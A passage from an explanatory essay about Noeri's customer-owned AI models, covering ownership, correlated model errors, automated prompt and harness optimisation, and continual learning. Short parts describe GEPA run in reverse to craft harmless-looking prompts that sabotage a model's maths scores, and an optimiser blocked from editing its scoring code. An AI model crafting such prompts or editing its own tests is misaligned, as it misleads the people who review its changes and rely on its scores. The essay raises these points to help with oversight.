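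Records may not be enough either. In *Owned AI*, Zinner (2026) imagines a policy team that loses its AI supplier. The team still has every finished document but can no longer explain the reasoning behind them, because the sources, rejected suggestions and repeated corrections were all in the supplier's system.

It is also unclear whether the company rightfully owns this knowledge. Ritter (2026), in *Gordon Ritter*, points out that AI systems learn from how people reason and decide, and that nobody has settled who owns the result. When a claims handler with thirty years' experience corrects an agent every day, the agent gradually learns some of that handler's judgement. Noeri promises customers that their AI will "remain entirely yours", meaning that it belongs to the employer.

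### What a customer would own

According to Dina, Noeri promises companies ownership of their AI, but it gives few details. It has not published its contracts, so the last column of this table is partly inference.

| Part of the system | What the customer keeps | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Its records and the corrections its staff make | Privacy law and the terms of any closed model that produced some of the data |
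| Harness | Instructions, tools and order of steps | Any closed model or outside service that the harness calls |
| Parameters | The fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model | The base model's licence, and machines to run it on |
| Improvement loop | Nothing that Noeri has announced | Noeri |

A customer that left Noeri should therefore be able to keep using the latest version of its agent. If the contract didn't also include the software that runs the loop, the agent would stop improving unless the customer's engineers improved it by hand.

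The customer also doesn't own the base model, the open-weight model that Noeri starts from, but uses it under a licence whose terms depend on the model. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Meta's licence for Llama 4, from April 2025, gives no rights to companies based in the European Union. A developer usually can't take back a copy that someone has already downloaded under a permissive licence, but it can keep its next model closed. Alibaba had released many open-weight models under the name Qwen, but it kept its largest, Qwen3-Max, closed in September 2025.

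Noeri used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from a Chinese lab, as the base model in its tests on law, finance and enterprise operations. A company that runs the model on its own machines sends no data to DeepSeek. But it relies on DeepSeek to keep publishing good models, and a regulator or a large client might object to a Chinese model wherever it runs. Other open models are available. In *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, Rogge (2026) tested six on engineering problems, including Hy4, from the Chinese company Tencent, and Inkling-2-Mini, from the American startup Thinking Machines Lab. Noeri hasn't published results for any American base model, so it is hard to say what a customer would give up by insisting on one.

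### Falling prices and the burden of upkeep

A company might also do well to wait. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose an insurer's own model handles claims as well as the best rented model at a tenth of the price. If the rented price of that quality falls at Epoch AI's rate and the insurer's own costs stay the same, the two prices will be equal after

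log 10 / log 13 ≈ 0.9 years

or about eleven months. A fivefold advantage would last between seven and eight months.

The insurer's costs could also fall, because open-weight models are getting better and cheaper too, and the insurer can move its data and harness to a new one and train again. Epoch AI's estimate also comes from public benchmarks, and getting better at science questions doesn't teach a general model which garages inflate their repair estimates in hail season. But the insurer could include that information in a general model's instructions, and better models make better use of instructions.

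This suggests that the parameters lose value faster than any other part of the system. A good set of old claims with verified outcomes can train or test any future model, including a rented one. A company that spends on those records first will lose less if the price of general models keeps falling sharply.

A company that owns its model also has to maintain it. When a company rents a model, the supplier runs the machines, fixes security holes and trains the replacement. An owner has to do this itself or pay somebody to, and it must test its agent again after every change. Neely admits that training a model well on a company's own work takes people who have done it before, and that most of them work at a handful of labs. Noeri says its system automates much of the work. That is a good reason to buy from Noeri, but it also means the customer has swapped one supplier it can't easily replace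 for another. The important difference is that the customer keeps a working model if the relationship ends.

### Blind spots

The essay's broadest claim, which Noeri repeats on its home page, is that if a small group owned the only superintelligence, everyone else would inherit whatever it failed to see. No company can buy a superintelligence today, but the reasoning also applies to ordinary models that many companies share.

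If ten insurers use the same model, and it has a 10% chance of missing a new kind of fraud, there is a 10% chance that the fraud works on all ten. If each insurer has its own model with the same 10% chance of missing it, and the models fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Having many models makes it likely that somebody notices a mistake and can warn the rest, even though the average number of insurers fooled is one in both cases.

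But models built on the same base won't fail independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the base model can't recognise the fraud and no insurer's fine-tuning fixes this. Suppose also that when the base model can recognise it, each insurer's version independently misses it about 5.3% of the time, which keeps each version's overall miss rate at 10%. The chance that all ten miss it is then about 5%. That is half the risk of sharing one model, but hundreds of millions of times the risk with fully independent models.

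Choi's research gives some reason to worry about this. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), of which she was senior author, measured how much language models repeat themselves and each other. Its lead author, Liwei Jiang, had also led the work on Delphi. The team collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that users had asked chatbots, such as requests for a slogan or a story idea. For the main comparison, 25 models from different companies each answered 100 of these questions 50 times, with settings that allowed plenty of randomness.

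To compare the answers, the researchers converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's own answers to a question was above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. In the paper's best-known example, the models wrote metaphors about time, and their answers fell into two clusters, a large one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver.

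The team also collected 31,250 human ratings and preferences, with 25 people judging each item. Automated judges, including the reward models developers use in training, matched human judgments less closely when several answers were about equally good or when people disagreed with each other. Using such judges in training could push models towards one accepted style, which would help explain the sameness.

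A re-analysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, has since cast doubt on parts of the paper. They labelled what each metaphor compared time to and found that the answers did not fall into two clusters. They also objected that the original paper compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, because any two metaphors about time will look alike next to a slogan or a recipe. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, though some remains after allowing for this. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, whereas the original paper had concluded that the remedy must come from training. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

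Even if it is, sameness in metaphors is poor evidence about fraud detection, where models ought to agree because there is a right answer. The concern there is that they might make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues tested for this in more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random errors on questions with four options. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different developers. Using several good base models would therefore help less than one might hope.

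Fine-tuning does make models differ on the work it covers. Two insurers with opposite policies on late claims would end up with models that decide them differently. Fine-tuning is less likely to change how the models handle subjects that neither insurer trains on. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models of the time repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. An American agency is not a neutral judge of this, and those models are now old. But a company that fine-tuned one of them on hail damage would have had no reason to expect the model's answers about Taiwan to change.

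### One model with many views

Choi has also worked on a different remedy, making a single model accommodate many views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen with Choi and others, defines three ways to do this. Suppose someone asks whether an insurer should pay a claim reported two days late.

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer. If W(x) is the set of reasonable answers to the question x, the model's output is all of W(x). Here it would set out the case for paying, for refusing and for paying a reduced amount. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable.
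- A steerable model faithfully takes on whatever perspective it is told to. Given the insurer's lenient policy it would pay, and given a strict one it would refuse.
- A distributional model gives each answer as often as some population would. If 70% of experienced claims handlers would pay, it says "pay" 70% of the time.

An insurer mostly wants steerability, because it wants the model to follow its policy. Giving random answers in proportion to staff opinion would be unsuitable for settling claims, though it could be useful for predicting how customers will react to a new rule. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies steerability to organisations. In one of the areas it tested, models that differed greatly in how well their reasoning followed an organisation's policy were about equally accurate in their final decisions. A company that checks only the outcomes could therefore own a model that reaches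 the right answers by rules other than its own, and not find out until an unusual case came along.

None of the three definitions requires more than one model. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a base model with several smaller ones, each representing a community, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained one small model to give a range of views by itself. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation, which adapts one model to each user's values, as a form of steerability. A central provider could therefore offer a good deal of variety, but it would still decide how far customers could steer the model, and it could later change that limit. An insurer that holds the parameters doesn't need a provider's permission to steer the model.

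### Spreading power

Choi and Guestrin have the most support on this question of control. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argued that the dominant vision of AI wrongly treats intelligence as autonomous rather than social, and that it concentrates power and resources in an engineering elite. Glen Weyl, a Microsoft economist and co-author of the paper, went further in a talk covered by the Harvard Gazette in *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). He said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, in the form of collective systems rather than a machine.

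Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, makes an argument closer to Noeri's, as Wheatley notes. It also sells something similar, a service called Tinker that lets customers fine-tune open-weight models on the lab's computers and download the result. Both companies make money if businesses believe they need their own models. The argument may still be right, but this is a reason to look for support elsewhere.

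Siddarth and colleagues want AI that many people take part in and that helps them cooperate. Noeri would spread ownership among companies, a much narrower group. An insurer's customers and claims handlers would have no more say over the insurer's own model than over one from OpenAI. Competition might help customers a little, since those who dislike one insurer's decisions could switch to another whose model works differently.

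Wide ownership also makes oversight harder. A regulator can question the few companies that make the leading closed models, and each of those companies can watch for misuse and correct a fault for all its customers at once. Nobody can do that for thousands of privately altered models. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models mostly don't apply to such alterations. Under guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if, as a rough test, the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than an insurer's fine-tuning would use.

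Defenders of open-weight models can reply that the insurer is already answerable for how it treats claims, whatever software it uses, and that its private copy adds little danger because anyone can download the original. The second point holds only if the copy stays close to the original. If improvement loops work as well as Noeri hopes, some customers' models will become much more capable than the published models they started from, and outsiders may not know which ones.

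## How can an AI agent improve its own instructions and tools?

Noeri has outlined an improvement loop that starts from an open-weight model and then improves "the data, the harness, and the models". The loop learns from corrections. When a claims handler overrules the agent, for example, the correction in effect labels the case, so Noeri expects to need few other labels. Noeri says on its product page that the system also creates new tools when the existing ones fall short, and trains its own models so that each part of a job runs on the model that does it best.

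Dina reports that each proposed change still goes to a person for approval. This makes the product more cautious than most published methods for improving agents, which keep or reject changes based only on a test score.

Noeri does not explain on its product page how the system writes a proposal, how many failures it needs first, or how it tests a change before the reviewer sees it. The company does say there that it runs every experiment "in production". That could mean that unapproved versions handle real insurance claims, or that they make decisions in the background for comparison while the approved version handles the claims.

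The best public guide to the details is research that Noeri's team published before the company existed. Guestrin co-wrote a paper on improving instructions through written criticism, and Choi and Pan Lu co-wrote one on agents that plan how to use tools. Other groups have since built systems that rewrite an entire harness. We can only infer how much of this Noeri's product uses.

### Criticism in place of gradients

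Training a neural network requires working out how each parameter affects the final error. Suppose raising a parameter by one unit raises its layer's output by two, and raising that output by one unit raises the error by three. The error then rises by 2 × 3 = 6 for each unit of the parameter. This rate is the parameter's gradient. Because it is positive, lowering the parameter should reduce the error. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, starts from the error and works back through the network, multiplying these rates at each layer.

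An agent's instructions are text, so they have no gradient. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, kept the idea of working backwards but had a language model write a criticism at each step instead of calculating a number. Their simplest example has two calls to a model:

answer = model(instructions + question)

evaluation = model(evaluation instructions + answer)

Suppose an insurer's agent writes a letter refusing a hail claim, and the evaluation is that the letter gives no reason. TextGrad then calls a model three more times. In the first call, the model reads the letter and the evaluation and writes that the letter should quote the clause that excludes hail. In the second, it reads the instructions, the letter and this criticism, and writes that the instructions don't require a clause. In the third, it rewrites the instructions so that the agent must quote the relevant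 clause in every refusal.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write the middle call in the notation of calculus:

∂evaluation/∂instructions = ∇(instructions, answer, ∂evaluation/∂answer)

Each ∂ term is a written criticism, and ∇ is a request for a model to write one. The criticism of the instructions depends on the criticism of the answer, just as an early layer's gradient in a neural network depends on the gradients of later layers. In a longer chain, each link between two steps needs at most one extra model call. If several later steps use the same output, TextGrad collects criticism from all of them.

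A written criticism is only loosely analogous to a numerical gradient. A small enough step in the direction a gradient gives will reduce the error, but following a criticism may not, because the criticism can be wrong. When the researchers used TextGrad to improve instructions, they therefore tried each new version on a separate set of questions and kept it only if the score went up.

In those experiments, the cheap model GPT-3.5 answered the questions and the stronger GPT-4o wrote the criticism. After 12 rounds of three questions each, accuracy at counting objects rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. The new instructions told the model to list every item with its quantity before adding them up. Accuracy also rose from 72.9% to 81.1% on school maths problems and from 76.7% to 79.8% at sorting words. DSPy, a rival method that searches for worked examples to put in the prompt, matched these results on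 maths and sorting but reached only 84.9% on counting.

TextGrad can also revise a single answer instead of the instructions. GPT-4o solved 23% of a set of hard programming problems without help, 31% with an earlier self-criticism method called Reflexion, and 36% with TextGrad. Revising an answer doesn't make the agent better at the next problem, so the work on instructions is what matters for Noeri's loop.

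GPT-3.5 is now very old, and current models probably don't need instructions to make a list before counting. General advice like this has lost much of its value. But a company's instructions can still add plenty of details that no model can infer, such as which clause an insurer wants its letters to quote.

### Keeping more than one candidate

TextGrad keeps revising the best instructions found so far, a greedy strategy that can get stuck on a version that is good but hard to improve. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pool of different versions instead.

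In each round, GEPA picks a version from the pool and runs the agent on a few tasks. A language model then reads the current prompt, the record of what the agent did, the score and any written feedback, such as an error message from a failed program. It identifies what went wrong and rewrites the prompt for one part of the agent. Agrawal and colleagues call this a mutation, by analogy with evolution. If the new version does better than the old one on the same tasks, it joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a larger validation set.

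GEPA differs from other methods in how it chooses which prompt to revise next. It keeps every prompt that scores best on at least one case, unless another prompt is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere. It then picks one at random, in proportion to the number of cases each prompt leads. Suppose prompt A gets the best score on six hail claims and prompt B on three theft claims. A greedy method would drop B because A is better overall. GEPA would keep both and revise A twice as often as B, so the instructions that help B with theft claims stay available. Across four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

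For example, an agent answering questions that needed several documents started with a one-line instruction to write a second search query. The prompt GEPA evolved from it included an explanation that the first search usually covers only one of the things in the question, and an instruction to use the second to look for the missing piece without rephrasing the original question.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's parameters. Both started from Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion parameters. The average score over six tasks was 45.2% at the start, 48.9% after GRPO and 54.9% with GEPA's prompts. GEPA used about 3,900 attempts at the tasks on average, compared with 24,000 for GRPO.

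Almost all of GEPA's lead came from two tasks in which the agent had to search through documents, where it won by 19.0 and 13.7 points. Its lead on the other four tasks averaged less than a point, and on competition maths it lost, 32.0% to 38.0%. The results suggest that when an agent fails because it searches badly, a few sentences of good advice can help more than thousands of rounds of practice, but they don't show that better prompts can replace training in general.

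GEPA also works on closed models, because it needs only their outputs. It improved GPT-4.1 mini's results by 12.2 points, about twice TextGrad's 6.1. Prompts that GEPA had evolved for Qwen3 8B improved GPT-4.1 mini's results by 9.0 points when used unchanged. A company that replaces its model may therefore keep much, but not all, of the improvement from its evolved instructions.

The researchers also ran GEPA in reverse to find instructions that made a model worse. It added trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins to an ordinary prompt, and GPT-5 mini's score on competition maths fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's responses ended with placeholder text from the instructions instead of an answer. A reviewer who read only that prompt would have thought it odd but harmless, so reviewers need test results as well as the text of a change.

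### Rewriting the whole harness

Telling an agent to check a policy's exclusions won't help if it has no way to look them up. Researchers have moved from changing an agent's instructions to changing the connections between its parts, and then to changing its code, according to an overview of the field in *HarnessFlow* (2026). Changing the code required AI that could program well. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) think the approach in their paper *Meta-Harness* became practical only around the start of 2026.

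In Meta-Harness, a coding agent (Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6) rewrites the harness, while the model inside it stays the same. The agent has a folder containing the code of every harness tried so far, with their scores and full records of what happened on each task. It uses these to work out why earlier versions failed, then writes a new harness, which may change one line or the whole program. The system tests the new harness, adds the results to the folder and repeats. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. In the most demanding setting, the agent read a median of 82 files before each proposal.

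One test was to sort texts into categories, including matching descriptions of legal cases to 215 possible criminal charges. The discovered harness got 45% of the legal cases right, compared with 29% for the best earlier harnesses. Over three datasets it averaged 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best harness designed by people, and gave the model less than a quarter as much extra text to read. It did slightly worse on the chemistry dataset.

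Lee and colleagues also varied what the coding agent could see. When it saw only the code and scores of earlier harnesses, its median candidate scored 34.6%. Adding written summaries of the run records raised the median only to 34.9%, while the full records raised it to 50.0%. A company that wants to run such a loop should therefore keep its agents' complete logs, because a summary may leave out the detail that explains a failure.

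Two other systems differ mainly in what they allow the optimiser to edit. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a method that tunes all the parts of a harness together, because a change that helps one part may harm another. *AutoSaddler* (2026) describes one that analyses failures and then patches the prompts, the tools or the middleware, the code that runs between the model and its tools. It blocks access to the scoring code so the optimiser can't raise its score by editing the test. AutoSaddler tunes an agent before it is used, whereas Noeri says its own loop continues while the agent is in use.

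How good are AI systems at this kind of engineering? To find out, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, gave five leading models the job of improving simple harnesses for four tasks. They measured the normalised gain

g = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved. On OfficeQA, a test of questions about business documents, the best result was a gain of 0.67 from a starting score of 34%. That works out at a final score of about 78%.

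The automatic results look less impressive beside harnesses that anyone can download. They were ahead on two tasks and behind on the other two. Without any tuning, the best of five ready-made harnesses scored 73% on OfficeQA. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the best ready-made harness scored 61%, while the best automatic result was about 45%. Ursekar and colleagues found that weak harnesses improved far more than strong ones, so a company should try a good ready-made harness before paying anyone to improve a bad one.

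Some improvements also cost more to run. In one of the OfficeQA runs, Claude Opus 5 first fixed faults in the agent, such as answering too early. Its last three changes only raised the number of parallel attempts at each question, from three to six. Noeri tracks cost as well as quality. An improvement loop that tracks only quality may come to rely on more computing to raise accuracy.

### One round on a claims agent

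A hypothetical insurer has logs of 200 claims that its agent decided and an experienced handler later checked. It divides them as Ursekar and colleagues do, with 80 claims for finding faults, 40 for choosing between possible repairs and 80 for a final test. The part of the system that proposes repairs has full access to the first 80, receives only total scores on the 40, and has no access to the last 80.

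The agent got 20 of the first 80 claims wrong. In 12 of those, it approved hail damage that the policy excluded. The logs show that the agent read the main policy each time, but the exclusion was in an endorsement, a separate document that changes the policy's terms. The system tried three repairs on the 40 claims.

| Version (all numbers invented) | Correct decisions out of 40 | Cost per claim |
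|---|---|---|
| Current agent | 30 | 10 cents |
| New instruction: "Check for exclusions" | 32 | 10 cents |
| New tool that fetches endorsements | 35 | 12 cents |
| Larger model for the decision | 33 | 25 cents |

The instruction helps a little, since the agent now sometimes asks for a human when it can't find the exclusions. The tool does best, but it beats the larger model by only two claims, which could easily be luck. It also costs less than half as much as the larger model.

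On the 80 claims in the final test, the current agent makes 60 correct decisions and the version with the tool makes 68. The new version corrects ten of the current agent's mistakes and makes two new ones. If the tool made no difference, each of these 12 changes would be equally likely to be an improvement or a new mistake, and ten or more would be improvements only about 2% of the time. The tool adds 2 cents to the cost of each claim, or $1.60 in total for eight more correct decisions.

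The proposal then goes to a claims manager, with an explanation, the tool's short program and the 12 changed decisions. The manager sees that in both new mistakes, the customer had paid extra to restore their hail cover, but the tool had fetched the exclusion and not the later document that cancelled it. The manager rejects the proposal, which would have been approved on its score alone, and asks for a tool that returns every endorsement in date order.

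The revised tool gets both claims right, for a total of 70 out of 80. But that score is no longer a fair estimate of its accuracy, because the manager used two of the test claims to design the repair. The insurer needs new claims to test it fairly, and a loop that runs for months will need a steady supply of them. The manager approves the revised tool after it also does well on the next month's claims.

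The next round will probably achieve less. One fault caused 12 of the original 20 mistakes, while the other eight may each have a different cause that appears only once in the logs. This round also improved the insurer's agent without changing the process that improves it, so the system is no better at finding faults. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems whose gains help them produce further gains, and notes that repeated optimisation doesn't establish this by itself.

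### What a better harness cannot do

A new harness can make an agent succeed more often at tasks it could already do sometimes, or let it do tasks it could never do before. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, separated these effects by giving agents many attempts at each task and measuring pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time will usually fail on its first attempt but has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts (1 − 0.9⁶⁴). An agent that lacks the necessary ability will fail all 64 times.

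They ran Meta-Harness on an open-weight model with about 20 billion parameters and tested it on 100 legal cases. The new harness raised the success rate on a single attempt by 25 points. But when given 64 attempts at each case, the model solved 53 cases at least once with the original harness and 56 with the new one, which added seven cases and lost four. Most of the 25 points came from cases the model could already solve sometimes.

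On a single attempt, a model six times larger with the original harness scored 16 points below the small model with the improved harness. The larger model overtook the small one at 11 attempts and had solved 60 cases by the 64th attempt. The first attempt matters most to an insurer, which can't decide a claim 64 times and pick the right answer afterwards. The small model would therefore be the better choice for these cases, though the larger one could do some things that no change to the harness had enabled the small one to do.

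The exception is when the agent lacks information. On a question about who produced the film *Blow Out*, the original harness made the agent repeat the question as its second search, and it never found the right page in 128 attempts. The improved harness made it search for the name it had just found. The agent then reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. The insurer's endorsement tool likewise supplies a fact that the model could not have known. Even so, on the hardest questions in that test, the best improved harness solved 73% at least once, barely more than the original's 71%, while a model four times the size solved 78%.

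*In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, including Choi and Pan Lu, 2025) lets us compare a better harness with a better model in the same agent. The paper introduces AgentFlow, which divides the work between four modules. With a hail claim, the planner would decide what to find out next and which tool to use, such as a search for endorsements. The executor would run the search, and the verifier would check the result and judge whether the agent had enough information to decide the claim. If not, the planner would choose another step, using a shared memory of the steps so far. Once the agent had enough information, the generator would write the decision.

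All four modules used the same small open-weight model, Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers designed the arrangement by hand and then trained only the planner. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded the planner when the agent's final answer was right.

| Average accuracy | Model alone | AgentFlow, untrained planner | AgentFlow, trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 15.5% | 47.2% | 57.3% |
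| General assistant tasks | 3.2% | 17.2% | 33.1% |
| Mathematics | 29.1% | 31.7% | 51.5% |
| Science questions | 50.0% | 56.5% | 63.5% |

The harness alone tripled the score on search questions, largely because it gave the model a search engine. In mathematics, it added less than three points, although one of its tools could write and run programs. Training the planner then added almost 20 points. The training data consisted of search and mathematics questions, which gave the planner practice for this kind of test that the harness could not provide.

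Li and colleagues tried two other ways to get a better planner. Using the much larger GPT-4o, without training it, raised the average over six tests by 5.8 points. Fine-tuning the small model to imitate GPT-4o's plans lowered the average by 19.0 points, apparently because the planner learned to copy plans but not to recover when a step went wrong. Reinforcement learning raised the average by 17.2 points. Training a planner can therefore help more than swapping in a stronger model, but the wrong kind of training can make a working agent much worse.

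## How can a model keep learning from its work without forgetting?

Li and colleagues trained AgentFlow's planner once, before putting it to work. Most developers also train a model, test it, release it and then leave its parameters alone. In *Test-Time Training*, a doctoral thesis, Sun (2023) pointed out that a fixed model has to be ready for every possible future, although only one will happen. An insurer's model, for example, has to be prepared for claims of every kind but sees only the ones that the insurer's own customers make.

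Changing a model's parameters still has drawbacks: every change requires new tests and, more seriously, training on something new can cause forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. Noeri describes Guestrin's work on continual learning, or learning after deployment, as the heart of the company. Members of its team have published several methods for continual learning, which its product may or may not use.

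### How retraining damages old abilities

If the insurer fine-tunes its model on last month's corrected claims, training reduces the error on those claims by adjusting parameters that the model also uses to write letters and read contracts. Nothing in the process rewards the model for writing good letters, so its letters can get worse without affecting the training.

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting in Qwen3 8B. They fine-tuned the model on correct solutions to programming problems, and its score on such problems rose from 27.9% to 42.7%. Its creative writing score, as judged by another language model, fell by about a third, from 13.7 to 8.9. Its general knowledge hardly changed, so a company that checked only general knowledge after an update would have missed the decline in creative writing.

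Fine-tuning can even make a model worse at the task it is training on. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) took a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and fine-tuned it on medical questions with final answers but no reasoning. Accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and responses became about 30% shorter, apparently because the model had learned to reason less. An insurer's old files have the same weakness, since they usually record a handler's decision but only part of the reasoning behind it.

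Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters. Danqi Chen, a co-author, is now on Noeri's founding team. The researchers trained each model on one task, such as arithmetic puzzles, and then tested it on others, including two safety tests. For a similar gain on the new task, fine-tuning consistently weakened the models' other abilities more. Smaller training steps reduced this forgetting, but then the models didn't learn the new task as well, even with more passes through the data.

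Chen and colleagues traced the difference to who writes the answers a model trains on. In ordinary fine-tuning, a person or another model writes them. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own latest attempts, which researchers call on-policy data. The model was already fairly likely to write these attempts, so training only has to shift probability among them. Copying someone else's answer may mean making very unlikely wording likely, which takes larger changes.

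They checked this explanation in two ways. First, they removed the penalty that reinforcement learning often includes for moving too far from the original model, which made little difference in most of their tests. Second, they fine-tuned models on correct answers the models had generated themselves. Answers generated once, before training, did not prevent the forgetting, but generating new ones at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. This is useful for a company because it takes much less computation than generating new answers at every training step.

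Chen and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker evidence than the tests on real models. They simulated a model as one or two bell curves and measured how much of an "old knowledge" curve it still covered after learning a new one. With two curves, an objective like fine-tuning lost 12 percentage points of the old coverage, while one like reinforcement learning kept it largely intact. With one curve, the fine-tuning objective did better, losing 64 points while the reinforcement learning objective lost 70. They argue that real models, which can do many things, are more like the two-curve version.

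### Learning from scores

The reinforcement learning in these studies is GRPO, the method that GEPA competed against. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and a program scores each one. The advantage of attempt i measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

where rᵢ is the attempt's own score. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the text of those with a negative advantage less probable.

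Suppose an insurer's model makes four attempts at a claim, and only the first matches the experienced handler's decision. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The standard deviation is

√((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4) ≈ 0.43

so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure has one of about −0.6. Some versions, including the one Hübotter and colleagues used, leave out the division, which would give 0.75 and −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always or almost never gets right.

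If all four attempts at a claim fail, every score equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. When a model gets a certain kind of claim right only 10% of the time, this will happen on about 66% of those claims (0.9⁴), even though they are the kind it most needs to learn from.

Even a useful score contains very little information. A result that is either right or wrong carries at most one bit, the amount in a fair coin toss. When the model succeeds 10% of the time, the average is lower, because failure is no surprise:

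−(0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

The model's written decision might be 400 tokens (words or parts of words) long. GRPO gives every token the same advantage, so if the decision fails because of one wrong sentence, training also discourages the correct dates and the polite opening. These mistakes average out over many attempts, which helps explain why GRPO needed so many more attempts than GEPA did.

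### Learning from feedback

A claims handler who overrules a model's decision often explains why. The model can learn much more from "We accept claims up to five days late" than from a score of zero. Jonas Hübotter and colleagues built a training method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), to use such explanations. Hübotter and his co-authors Thomas Kleine Buening and Andreas Krause have since joined Noeri. Guestrin was also a co-author.

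Distillation normally requires a stronger teacher, as in Choi's 2021 work with GPT-3. In SDPO, one model is both the student and the teacher. As the student, it answers a question. As the teacher, it receives feedback on that answer. It then goes through the student's answer one token at a time and calculates how likely each possible next token is given the feedback, without writing a new answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

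The distance between the two is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(i) is the student's probability for token i and q(i) is the teacher's, then

KL(p‖q) = sum over i of p(i) × log(p(i) / q(i))

The divergence is zero when the two agree on every token and grows as they disagree more. SDPO adds up the divergences at every position in the answer and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total.

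Suppose a claim arrived two days late, and the student's answer has reached the words "the insurer should". The student gives "pay" a probability of 0.3 and "refuse" 0.7. With the handler's comment in front of it, the teacher gives "pay" 0.9 and "refuse" 0.1. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is

0.3 × log(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.1) ≈ −0.33 + 1.36 = 1.03

If training raises the student's probability of "pay" to 0.6, the divergence falls to 0.31. Where the answer repeats the claim number, the student and teacher assign the same probabilities, so the divergence is zero and training doesn't adjust those tokens. Training therefore mostly corrects the part of the answer that was wrong. In an example from the paper, Qwen3 8B wrote a short program to list the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was not to include n. The teacher's probabilities differed from the student's mainly where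 the program set the end of the list.

This works for general rules, such as how late a claim may be filed, but it would not work for the hail endorsement in the earlier example. The student can't tell from the question whether a particular customer's policy has an endorsement, so training on feedback that includes this fact would teach it to guess. The model should use a tool to look up facts about a single customer.

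Because the teacher is the same model as the student, it also changes during training unless it is frozen. When Hübotter and colleagues let it change freely, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy was 36.1%. Freezing the teacher at its starting point gave 48.8%, and letting it change but keeping it close to that point gave 50.6%.

The main test used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest questions. As feedback, the model received error messages, failed tests and any successful solution it had found itself.

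| Qwen3 8B | Programming | Creative writing | Average of four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9 | 13.7 | 43.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 42.7 | 8.9 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 10.8 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 11.1 | 42.4 |

SDPO learned the most and forgot the least, and it reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. But it did forget something, and its lead over GRPO on the four other tests, which include creative writing, is only 0.6 points. The programming scores come from problems the model had practised on, though the final scoring used a fuller set of tests, so they show little about how well it would do on new problems.

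A second set of experiments did use new questions, which covered four sciences and choosing the right tool call. There was no written feedback, so the teacher saw one of the model's own successful attempts instead. SDPO averaged 70.2% against 66.6% for GRPO and scored higher in seven of ten comparisons. Its answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, which would make the trained model cheaper to run.

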